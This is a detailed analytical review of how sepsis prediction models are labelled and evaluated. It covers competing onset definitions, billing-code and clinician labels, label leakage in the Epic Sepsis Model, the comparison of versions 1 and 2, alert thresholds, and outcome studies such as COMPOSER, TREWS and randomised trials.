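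Much of the original gap between onset definitions came from which patients remained in the data. Cohen and colleagues had excluded anyone who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care. Defining onset as the earlier event put more patients inside those four hours, so that version of the study excluded more of them, and the remaining cases were harder to predict. When the researchers applied the strictest exclusions throughout, the gap between the suspicion time and the earlier event shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the neural network and from 4.0 to 2.2 for the decision trees. The survival model's 0.844 also fell to 0.795, which removed the misleading comparison. Published studies usually mix the effect of the definition with the effect of the exclusions, because the onset definition also determines which patients a rule like the four-hour one removes.

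Some choices affected the scores less. Widening or narrowing the window for the SOFA rise changed the number of patients considerably but barely changed the scores. Counting cultures of fluids other than blood lowered all nine scores by one to four points. The suspicion time's higher AUROC means that the moment of suspicion was easier to predict for those patients. Cohen and colleagues do not recommend the suspicion time because of that score, and they regard the SOFA rise as closer to what sepsis means clinically.

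### A hospital without culture records

Sometimes researchers have to use a different label because of the records available. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a neural network, trained on newer US data, on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on US patients held back from training and 0.67 on the Berlin patients. To catch 80% of the hours labeled positive, it would have raised 0.55 alarms an hour for Berlin patients without sepsis, compared with 0.25 for US patients without sepsis.

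The Berlin records contained no cultures, so the researchers treated three days of antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection. By definition, then, every septic patient in Berlin had such a course, compared with only 74% of those in the American data. The researchers acknowledge that their adapted label may be less specific. The drop in AUROC could come from different patients, different medical habits or a different label, and the study does not separate these explanations. Habits may matter because the network also received a marker for each missing value, which can reflect the tests doctors chose to order. Those choices can be informative about a patient, but the pattern may not hold in another hospital.

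The scoring method also affected the result. The 0.67 comes from scoring the model's predictions for every hour. When the researchers instead scored a single prediction per patient, six hours before onset, the same network got 0.61 on the same Berlin data.

### When clinicians would have treated

A model could predict Sepsis-3 onset perfectly and still prompt treatment later than clinicians recommend. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written accounts based on eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). An alert six hours before onset would count as a success against the label but would arrive about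 an hour after the average clinician wanted to treat.

All eight patients in the survey had sepsis, so it doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated just as early. The study in seven US hospitals found that doctors treat quite a few in practice. A model trained to predict when a doctor would start antibiotics would therefore learn to flag some patients without sepsis too. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the hospital wants an alert for sepsis or a prompt to consider treatment.

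### Training on two definitions at once

One response to competing labels is to combine them. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025) computed both Sepsis-3 and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) for 96,992 patients admitted through a Boston emergency department. Of the 10,175 who met Sepsis-3, 4,867 (47.8%) did not meet ASE. ASE is stricter about infection and generally requires at least four days of antibiotics.

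Patients who met only the Sepsis-3 definition more often had chronic kidney or liver disease, clotting disorders or bleeding. The labelling program may have contributed to this because it treated a patient's SOFA score before admission as zero unless the record showed otherwise. Kidneys that had worked badly for years could therefore look as if they had just failed.

The researchers trained one model on each label. Both models reached an AUROC of 0.88, but they learned somewhat different things. The Sepsis-3 model's three most important inputs were calcium, creatinine and platelets, the last two of which are part of SOFA. The ASE model's were calcium, glucose and bicarbonate. ASE also uses creatinine and platelets, but mainly in the form of a doubling or halving, which is hard to detect from the single median value that the models received for each test.

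A consensus model that combined the two did slightly better. Its AUROC was 0.90, and at 80% specificity it detected 83.7% of cases, compared with 80.5% and 80.9% for the separate models. But Chaganti and colleagues scored it against a different ground truth, which they had built from both labels, so some of its advantage may come from that change.

They also left unclear cases out. Under each definition, more than 11,600 patients did not meet the official rule but had a billing code for sepsis, a positive culture or, under Sepsis-3, a late rise in SOFA. These patients outnumbered the positive cases under either definition. Leaving them out makes the training data cleaner, but an alert used in an emergency department has to score them too.

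### Billing codes and doctors' opinions

Instead of computing whether a patient meets a definition, developers can use a diagnosis that someone has already made. The diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing are the easiest to obtain, and *Sepsis in silico*, a review, describes them as the main source of labels for medical machine learning. But these codes miss many patients with sepsis. *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* found that one common set of codes picked out 53% of the patients who were septic by a SOFA-based rule. An earlier study of more than 400 hospitals put the figure at 66%. A developer who trained a model on such codes would therefore label a third to a half of those patients as free of sepsis. The SOFA-based rule is only one definition, though, so some of the "missed" patients may have had doctors who considered sepsis and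 rejected it.

A diagnosis may also lack a usable time. In *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, the researchers had only the admission diagnosis for one of their databases, so they set the onset of sepsis to the time of admission to intensive care.

De Hond, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis labels defined by claims-based methods are ill-suited for training machine learning*, object to using billing codes as training labels. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues had instead asked an 18-member committee to label 375 emergency visits from the full records. Two experts judged each visit, and another settled any disagreements. This is a lot of work for 375 labels, and the committee still followed Sepsis-3.

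*Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) instead used the opinions of senior intensive-care doctors in the Mannheim unit, who filled in a short questionnaire about every patient at two o'clock each afternoon. They chose a working diagnosis from five options, ranging from neither SIRS nor sepsis to septic shock, and completed 7,291 forms over about a year.

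When a second doctor rated the same patients, agreement on whether a patient had sepsis was 0.94 on a scale similar to kappa. This is far above the 0.29 in Rhee and colleagues' survey, but the conditions were much easier. The Mannheim doctors worked in one unit and rated ordinary patients, including many who were clearly not septic. Their ratings may not have been fully independent, since four of six doctors interviewed said the questionnaire had led raters to discuss patients more regularly at shift changes. Schamoni and colleagues report that the doctors were told to use their own judgment and not apply guidelines strictly, but Lindner and colleagues report that they received no instructions. The same doctors agreed only slightly on whether a patient had a suspected infection, which is where a Sepsis-3 program starts.

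The computed labels matched the doctors' opinions poorly. Schamoni and colleagues compared the two day by day and found a kappa of 0.34. Lindner and colleagues counted a computed onset as timely if it fell within the 24 hours before a doctor first recorded sepsis. By that standard, Sepsis-3 and the older definition based on inflammation each caught about 55% of cases. The two definitions selected almost the same patients because both relied on the same pairing of cultures and antibiotics. In about one in six of the stays that doctors had labelled septic, the record contained no such pair.

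Disagreements also occurred in the other direction. On 157 forms, a doctor suspected an infection but did not diagnose sepsis, yet the patient's SOFA score was two or more in 153 of these cases. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the doctors thought something other than the infection had caused the organ trouble, a judgment that cannot be computed by a rule.

Training on the doctors' labels removes the formal circularity, since no fixed formula links the inputs to the answer, but the doctors still looked at the same laboratory results and knew the official definitions. The model learns to predict the opinion of a few senior doctors in one German unit, which may be what that unit wants but may not suit another hospital. The labels are also imprecise about timing, because a form filled in once a day shows only that sepsis began sometime in the previous 24 hours. *Ensembling Neural Networks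 for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (2022) therefore assumes an onset at the midpoint, two in the morning. That guess can be wrong by up to 12 hours, twice the warning time that Cohen and colleagues' models aimed to give.

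## Why did a widely used sepsis alert fail outside tests, and did a new label fix it?

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical-record software made by Epic Systems. For its first sepsis alert, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, the company counted patients as septic if a hospital had billed for sepsis. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

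The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Each hospital chooses the score at which the alert fires.

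### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Epic told customers to expect its sepsis model to have an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63. They ran version 1 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and used a stricter label than Epic's. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the CDC's surveillance rule, or had a sepsis billing code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

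With the threshold at 6, the alert fired in 6,971 hospital stays, and 843 of those (12%, its positive predictive value) were septic. It caught 33% of all septic stays (its sensitivity). Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. If they had rechecked patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

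Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before it switches the alert on. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases that the alert already missed. It would also have left the AUROC at 0.63, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the scores rank patients. Tuning could not have helped much with the ranking either, since version 1's weights were static, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

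Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the alert would probably have identified and doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis, set off the alert and did not get antibiotics by three hours after onset. An alert is meant to help such patients, but they account for only one in 38 of the hospital stays in which this one fired. About 60% of the septic patients whom the alert missed got timely antibiotics anyway, but roughly 680 had neither an alert nor prompt treatment.

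Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's own analysis was not wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he told the University of Michigan. He objected that Epic had built its model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although clinicians miss some cases.

### Better results under billing codes

Hospitals that tested version 1 against diagnosis codes got results closer to Epic's. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, found an AUROC of 0.73 over 8,206 stays and a PPV of 44% at a threshold of 5. Cull, Brevetta and Gerac (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, found an AUROC of 0.83 over 11,512 encounters at a large trauma centre. The alert caught 86% of cases there, with a PPV of 34%.

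Sepsis was more common in both studies than in Michigan (18% and 10% of stays, against 7%), which by itself raises PPV but doesn't explain the higher AUROCs. Part of the explanation may be that version 1 was good at predicting billing codes and bad at predicting sepsis. Billing codes alone also don't give researchers a time of onset after which to stop counting the model's scores, so a score that rises after everyone knows the patient is septic can count as a success. In Colorado, the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after doctors had first drawn blood for a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis.

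Performance also varied by hospital. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very sick. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 encounters and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but it attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

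### Scores from before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, they kept the same label (the CDC's rule or one based on SEP-1) and changed only the period in which version 1's scores counted. They used each patient's highest score in that period.

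| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the septic stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers removed the scores that followed such an order, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance.

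The likely explanation is label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, which enter the record and raise the score. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and Kamran and colleagues suspect this contributed. The drop was largest for scores from before the blood culture (to 0.53) and smallest for those from before fluids (to 0.61).

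Leakage probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Early in a stay the record contains less information: a median of 22 orders for tests and drugs at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. There are also fewer scores, and the highest of a few scores tends to be lower than the highest of many. To separate these effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. It fell as well, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1 lost 0.15 and the simple model lost 0.09, so perhaps more than half of version 1's loss would have occurred even without the orders as inputs. (This is only a rough guide, since the two models differ in other ways.)

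The same study explains much of the conflict among the earlier results. With the same model, patients and label, the AUROC at Michigan could be as high as 0.87 or as low as 0.47, depending on timing. The gap between the trauma centre's 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 is smaller than that range, so differences in timing alone could have produced it.

Version 1 also had timing problems when tested against Sepsis-3. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Of the alerts, 31% were for patients who had sepsis at some point in the visit, but only 7.6% were for patients who became septic in the six hours after the alert. Among septic patients with an alert, about half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

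### A new label and a new model

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic trained this version on the Sepsis-3 definition. A company spokesperson says in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that sepsis lacks a "single, universally accepted definition" and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed version 1.

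Epic also replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. And it let each health system refit the model to its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had refitted version 2. The researchers labelled patients by Sepsis-3 and, at each site, set the threshold so that version 2 caught 60% of cases.

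| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Median warning before Sepsis-3 onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Version 1, scored on the same label, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. It also did better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

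One hospital can't copy another's alert threshold, because the score is not a probability of sepsis and does not mean the same thing everywhere. A patient with a score of 20 would set off the alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals, although each hospital's threshold catches the same share of its cases. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have fewer false alarms but would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

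The comparison favours version 2 to some degree. Epic trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition, but trained version 1 on a different one. Version 2's alerts were also live during the study, while version 1 ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are half of the Sepsis-3 label, so version 2's alerts could have made some of its predictions come true. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the sepsis rate didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using version 1 for alerts.

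The third concerns patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count. Version 2's scores are unreliable at that stage, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded these patients. They made up 10% of septic encounters at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Counting them as missed cases lowers the sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The researchers excluded the same patients from version 1's results, so the exclusion inflates both versions' results more than it distorts the comparison between them.

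### One model scored on three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They trained it on about 250,000 past encounters from those hospitals, labelled by Sepsis-3. They then ran it on 198,494 new encounters between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so the alert could not influence the labels. They evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

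| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. When a hospital lowers its threshold, it catches more cases but usually has a lower PPV. The curve shows this trade-off, and the area under it is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity.

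By AUROC, the model scored highest on SEP-1, a definition it hadn't been trained on. This is possibly because SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation as well as organ dysfunction, so patients who meet it may have more obviously abnormal readings. By precision-recall, the model scored highest on Sepsis-3, and Dutta and colleagues summarise the results by saying that performance was highest on that definition.

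But the area under a precision-recall curve depends on how common the condition is. Random scores would give an area about equal to the share of patients with sepsis, which is 0.029 for Sepsis-3 and 0.012 for SEP-1. The model's area was about 8 times that baseline on Sepsis-3 and about 13 times on SEP-1. Part of Sepsis-3's lead comes from counting more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. A nurse will still find more of the alerts justified under Sepsis-3, but the lead isn't evidence that the model is better at recognizing Sepsis-3 patients.

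The mix of patients affects these figures even more than the definition does. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and fewer than 1 in 300 of those patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3. A model can raise its AUROC just by giving low scores to patients with minor injuries. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, AUROC was 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for ASE. The Michigan tests of version 1 covered hospital stays, so the difference between their 0.63 and the 0.89 here does not show that the model improved. Wong and colleagues' comparison is a better guide because it ran both versions on the same patients.

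### What a threshold of 9 means on the ward

Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between catching Sepsis-3 cases and avoiding false alarms, by a standard formula that gives the two equal weight. At that threshold the model flagged 21.2% of encounters and caught 82.4% of the Sepsis-3 cases. The rest follows from multiplication:

$$0.212 \times 198{,}494 \approx 42{,}100 \text{ flagged}, \qquad 0.824 \times 5{,}832 \approx 4{,}800 \text{ caught}$$

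$$\text{PPV} = \frac{4{,}800}{42{,}100} \approx 11.4\%$$

Over the 168-day study, the nine hospitals would have had to check about 250 flagged patients a day to find 29 with sepsis, and would have missed another six. The median warning time for those they found was 3.4 hours.

Some of the other 37,300 flagged patients were probably septic under another definition, but at most 6,247 could have been, even if every SEP-1 and ASE case were among them. At least 31,000 of the 42,100 flagged patients, or nearly three-quarters, therefore did not have sepsis under any of the three definitions. Changing the definition can change which patients count as successes, but most of the false alarms would remain.

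A hospital can reduce the burden by setting different thresholds for different patients. For those admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. It raised PPV to 19.5% but lowered sensitivity to 69.4%, and still flagged more than a third of these patients. No threshold in the study produced a PPV above 50%.

### Does version 2 work before doctors act?

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check. When they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, version 2's AUROC did not fall for Sepsis-3 or ASE and fell slightly for SEP-1. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But they also report a Sepsis-3 AUROC of 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order, compared with 0.89 overall.

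This conflicts with their conclusion, and lactate is an important exception. In Kamran and colleagues' data, a lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of septic stays, more often than antibiotics or cultures. If a lactate order is the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, 0.75 may be the most relevant figure in the paper.

A less worrying explanation may be that the analysis concentrated on patients who had a lactate test at all, a sicker group in which sepsis is more common and harder to tell from other illnesses. That would fit with the rise in the area under the precision-recall curve in the same analysis, from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that had simply lost information would be unlikely to improve on that measure. Wong and colleagues also found much smaller losses before lactate orders at their four sites, where AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.90. Version 2 therefore seems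 to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but how much less is uncertain.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of these AUROCs use one score per patient, usually the highest before onset. But an alert system produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to it without knowing what will happen later. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues measured how much this difference matters in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using version 2 and 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals.

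Researchers first evaluated the model using one score per patient. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the model produced six false alerts for every true one.

They then tested the predictions every hour, starting two hours after admission, by taking each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over the hours, AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

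The researchers argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. It doesn't count a false alarm on Monday if the patient becomes septic on Thursday. It also compares septic patients, whose median stay was 6.8 days, with patients who stayed a median of 4.7 hours and so had little time to set off a false alarm. Clinicians can't use the method in practice, because choosing the right eight-hour window requires knowing when sepsis will begin.

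Other researchers who scored individual predictions got higher figures than 0.62. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for Sepsis-3 within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 within twelve. One reason may be that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after patients arrive, so when all hours are pooled, distinguishing new arrivals from patients on their fourth day raises the AUROC. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect. Tuttle and colleagues also used Epic's general version of the model, without refitting it to their hospitals.

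Their label also differed. They describe it as Sepsis-3 but, like Kalantari and colleagues, used the quick bedside screen instead of the full SOFA score. As a result, different patients counted as septic in two tests of the same product, even though Sepsis-3 was the stated standard in both.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires, so staff don't receive the same warning repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later became septic had often set off an early false alarm, which silenced the alert during the hours when it might have helped.

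### Which change made the difference?

Version 2 is better than version 1, but Epic changed the label, the type of model and the method of fitting it at about the same time. To measure how much the label contributed, a study would need to train the same kind of model twice on the same patients, once with billing codes and once with Sepsis-3, and test both against several definitions. None of these studies did that. Chaganti and colleagues provide the closest evidence, though it is indirect. Their Sepsis-3 and ASE models had the same AUROC, each on its own label, so switching between computed definitions may not improve accuracy much. Billing codes are a cruder label than either, and replacing them could have helped more.

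Wong and colleagues list antibiotics among the suspected causes of version 1's failure and say that version 2 addressed the earlier concerns about method. Dutta and colleagues still list medication administration among version 2's inputs. If Epic removed antibiotics from those inputs or gave them less weight, that could partly explain version 2's better results before treatment. The new onset time could also partly explain them, because Epic no longer trained the model to predict when a clinician would act.

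The evidence on local fitting is mixed. Dutta and colleagues suggest that it may explain why version 2 did as well at their hospitals as in Epic's own tests. But Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 per patient without refitting, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems that had refitted the model. Even after refitting, version 2 did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most septic patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, than at the two referral centres, where more of them developed it later in a complicated stay.

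Singh's objection to the old label still applies to the new one, which also depends on doctors' orders. If version 2 raised an alert for a septic patient and the doctors never ordered a culture and antibiotics, the study by Wong and colleagues would have counted the alert as a false alarm. Version 2's warnings can also come later than clinicians want. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median alert came less than five hours before Sepsis-3 onset, while the clinicians in the study by Weissman and colleagues wanted to treat seven hours before onset.

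In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the alert, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

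## Can an alert help patients while its target stays disputed?

Doctors can agree on which patients died even when they disagree on which ones had sepsis. A hospital could therefore judge an alert by whether patients do better once staff receive it, instead of by whether it matches the right label. Suchi Saria, who founded the sepsis-software company Bayesian Health, says in an interview excerpted in *bayesian health is doing sepsis ai* (2026) that "changing outcomes is the real goal".

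Researchers don't often test alerts this way. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three looked at what happened after a hospital switched the alert on.

### Fewer deaths in San Diego

One of the best-known outcome studies evaluated COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. It makes no prediction for patients who differ too much from those it was trained on, which reduces false alarms. UC San Diego turned it on in two emergency departments in December 2022. When the estimated risk is high, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees a warning with the main reasons for it and can message a doctor from the same screen.

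*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the alert's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers report a 17% relative fall because they compare the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without the alert. They fitted that model to the earlier months, adjusting for season, age, other illnesses and Covid. Some adjustment makes sense, because deaths from sepsis tend to rise in winter and the five months were mostly winter. But more of the 1.9-point benefit comes from the predicted rise than from the recorded fall. The prediction was also uncertain (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

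The researchers estimated that deploying COMPOSER saved 22 lives, which is a lot for the number of alerts. It produced about 235 a month, or roughly 1,100 in all, and in earlier tests about 20% of its alerts were correct. At that rate, it flagged about 225 patients with sepsis. About 26 of them would have died at the predicted rate of 11.4%, so the alerts would have had to save 22 of those 26 to account for the whole estimate. Perhaps more of the alerts were correct than in the earlier tests, or the flagged patients were sicker than average. The researchers also suggest that the project made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who never set off an alert. Chance may also explain part of the estimate.

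### How the definition returns through the denominator

A sepsis death rate depends on which patients count as septic. In San Diego, a patient counted only if doctors had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, so it can change which patients the death rate includes.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 septic patients, of whom 103 die. It then introduces an alert, and doctors culture and treat 100 more people with mild infections who would not have met the definition before. Two of these 100 die, as they would have without the alert.

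$$\frac{103}{1{,}000} = 10.3\% \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{103 + 2}{1{,}000 + 100} \approx 9.5\%$$

The death rate falls by as much as the recorded rate did in San Diego, and the alert has saved nobody.

The study may also have counted extra mild cases as septic. The number of patients counted as septic rose 11%, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, though winter infections could explain that. But the septic patients looked about equally ill in both periods, with the same median SOFA score and median lactate. The share who needed drugs to raise their blood pressure was 6.8% before and 6.9% after. This is only slightly reassuring, because the extra mild cases in the invented hospital would lower that share only from 6.8% to about 6.2%, and a study with 1,152 patients in its second period could easily miss such a change.

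Cull and colleagues, who also reported some of the better accuracy results for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, compared deaths before and after their hospital began using it. Among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, the death rate was 24.3% before the change and 15.9% after it. With adjustment for other differences, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower (95% confidence interval 20% to 61%). When deaths are this common, the percentage drop in odds is larger than the drop in risk, which was about 35% before adjustment.

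Selecting patients by score gives doctors' diagnoses less influence over who is counted, but doctors' orders still feed into the score. And if staff started treating the most obvious cases sooner, those patients would leave the group still waiting for antibiotics, and the death rate among the rest could fall without any of them getting better care. Cull and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

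*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert. But if many of those studies share a problem with the denominator, the pooled figure has it too.

The simplest way around the problem is to measure outcomes for all patients, whether or not they had sepsis. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, does this for an Epic alert at one health system, using all 101,138 hospital encounters. After clinicians could see the alert, 1.21% of patients died, compared with 1.82% predicted without it. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted (43.5% compared with 47.0%), so the alert doesn't seem to have led to a surge of unnecessary treatment.

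Changing who gets labelled septic cannot lower deaths from all causes, but the size of the fall is suspicious. Deaths were a third lower than predicted. A sepsis alert can do little for someone dying of a stroke, so for the alert to explain the fall, deaths among septic patients would have to have dropped by more than a third. The two periods may also cover different kinds of patients, since the study includes about 195 encounters a day before the change and only 111 a day after it.

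### Comparing patients at the same time

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the main analysis covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert, patients were less likely to die, and had less organ failure and shorter stays.

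Everyone in this comparison had sepsis and an alert, so a change in the label over time can't explain the difference. But the study didn't randomize the confirmations. Clinicians may be slower to confirm an alert when a patient has a confusing mix of illnesses and might do worse anyway, or when the ward is short of staff and all care is slower. The study is better evidence that responding to an alert helps patients than that installing an alert system does.

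That distinction matters because staff ignore many alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The paper attributes TREWS's better results in large part to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but notes that the two systems differ in several other ways, including what they were trained to predict. In San Diego, nurses closed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts without responding.

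Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because chance decides who gets the alert. The review that describes TREWS includes two. In the first, a US emergency department tested an Epic alert that also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without it. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 was 24.1 with the alert and 22.5 without it. According to an Epic employee in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the trial was at MetroHealth in Ohio, which stopped it early because the results were so good. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit, since a lucky run makes stopping more likely. Some of the benefit may also have come from involving the pharmacist.

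In the second trial, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. This is a measure of care, so it shows a benefit to patients only if faster antibiotics help them. A smaller trial, with 142 patients, did find fewer deaths in hospital.

Even in a randomised trial, an alert can affect which patients are counted. The MetroHealth and Thai results cover only patients with sepsis, so this could have happened if staff or a computer program decided who had sepsis after patients were randomised. A trial can avoid the problem by reporting deaths among all the patients assigned to each group, but it then needs far more patients because most of them never have sepsis.

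### The labels that the FDA accepted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews some sepsis alerts as medical devices, asks that their output agree with a label but does not require proof that patients do better. Its rules for this type of software (FDA, 2024) require a "clinically justified" ground truth and a description of how the developer arrived at it, but don't prescribe a definition of sepsis.

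The FDA wrote those rules when it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines up to 22 measurements into a score for patients whose doctors suspect sepsis enough to order a blood culture. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, three physicians read each patient's whole record and applied Sepsis-3. They also judged whether an infection had caused the organ failure, which a program that computes the label does not do. Physicians who couldn't tell still had to choose, and the majority decided the label.

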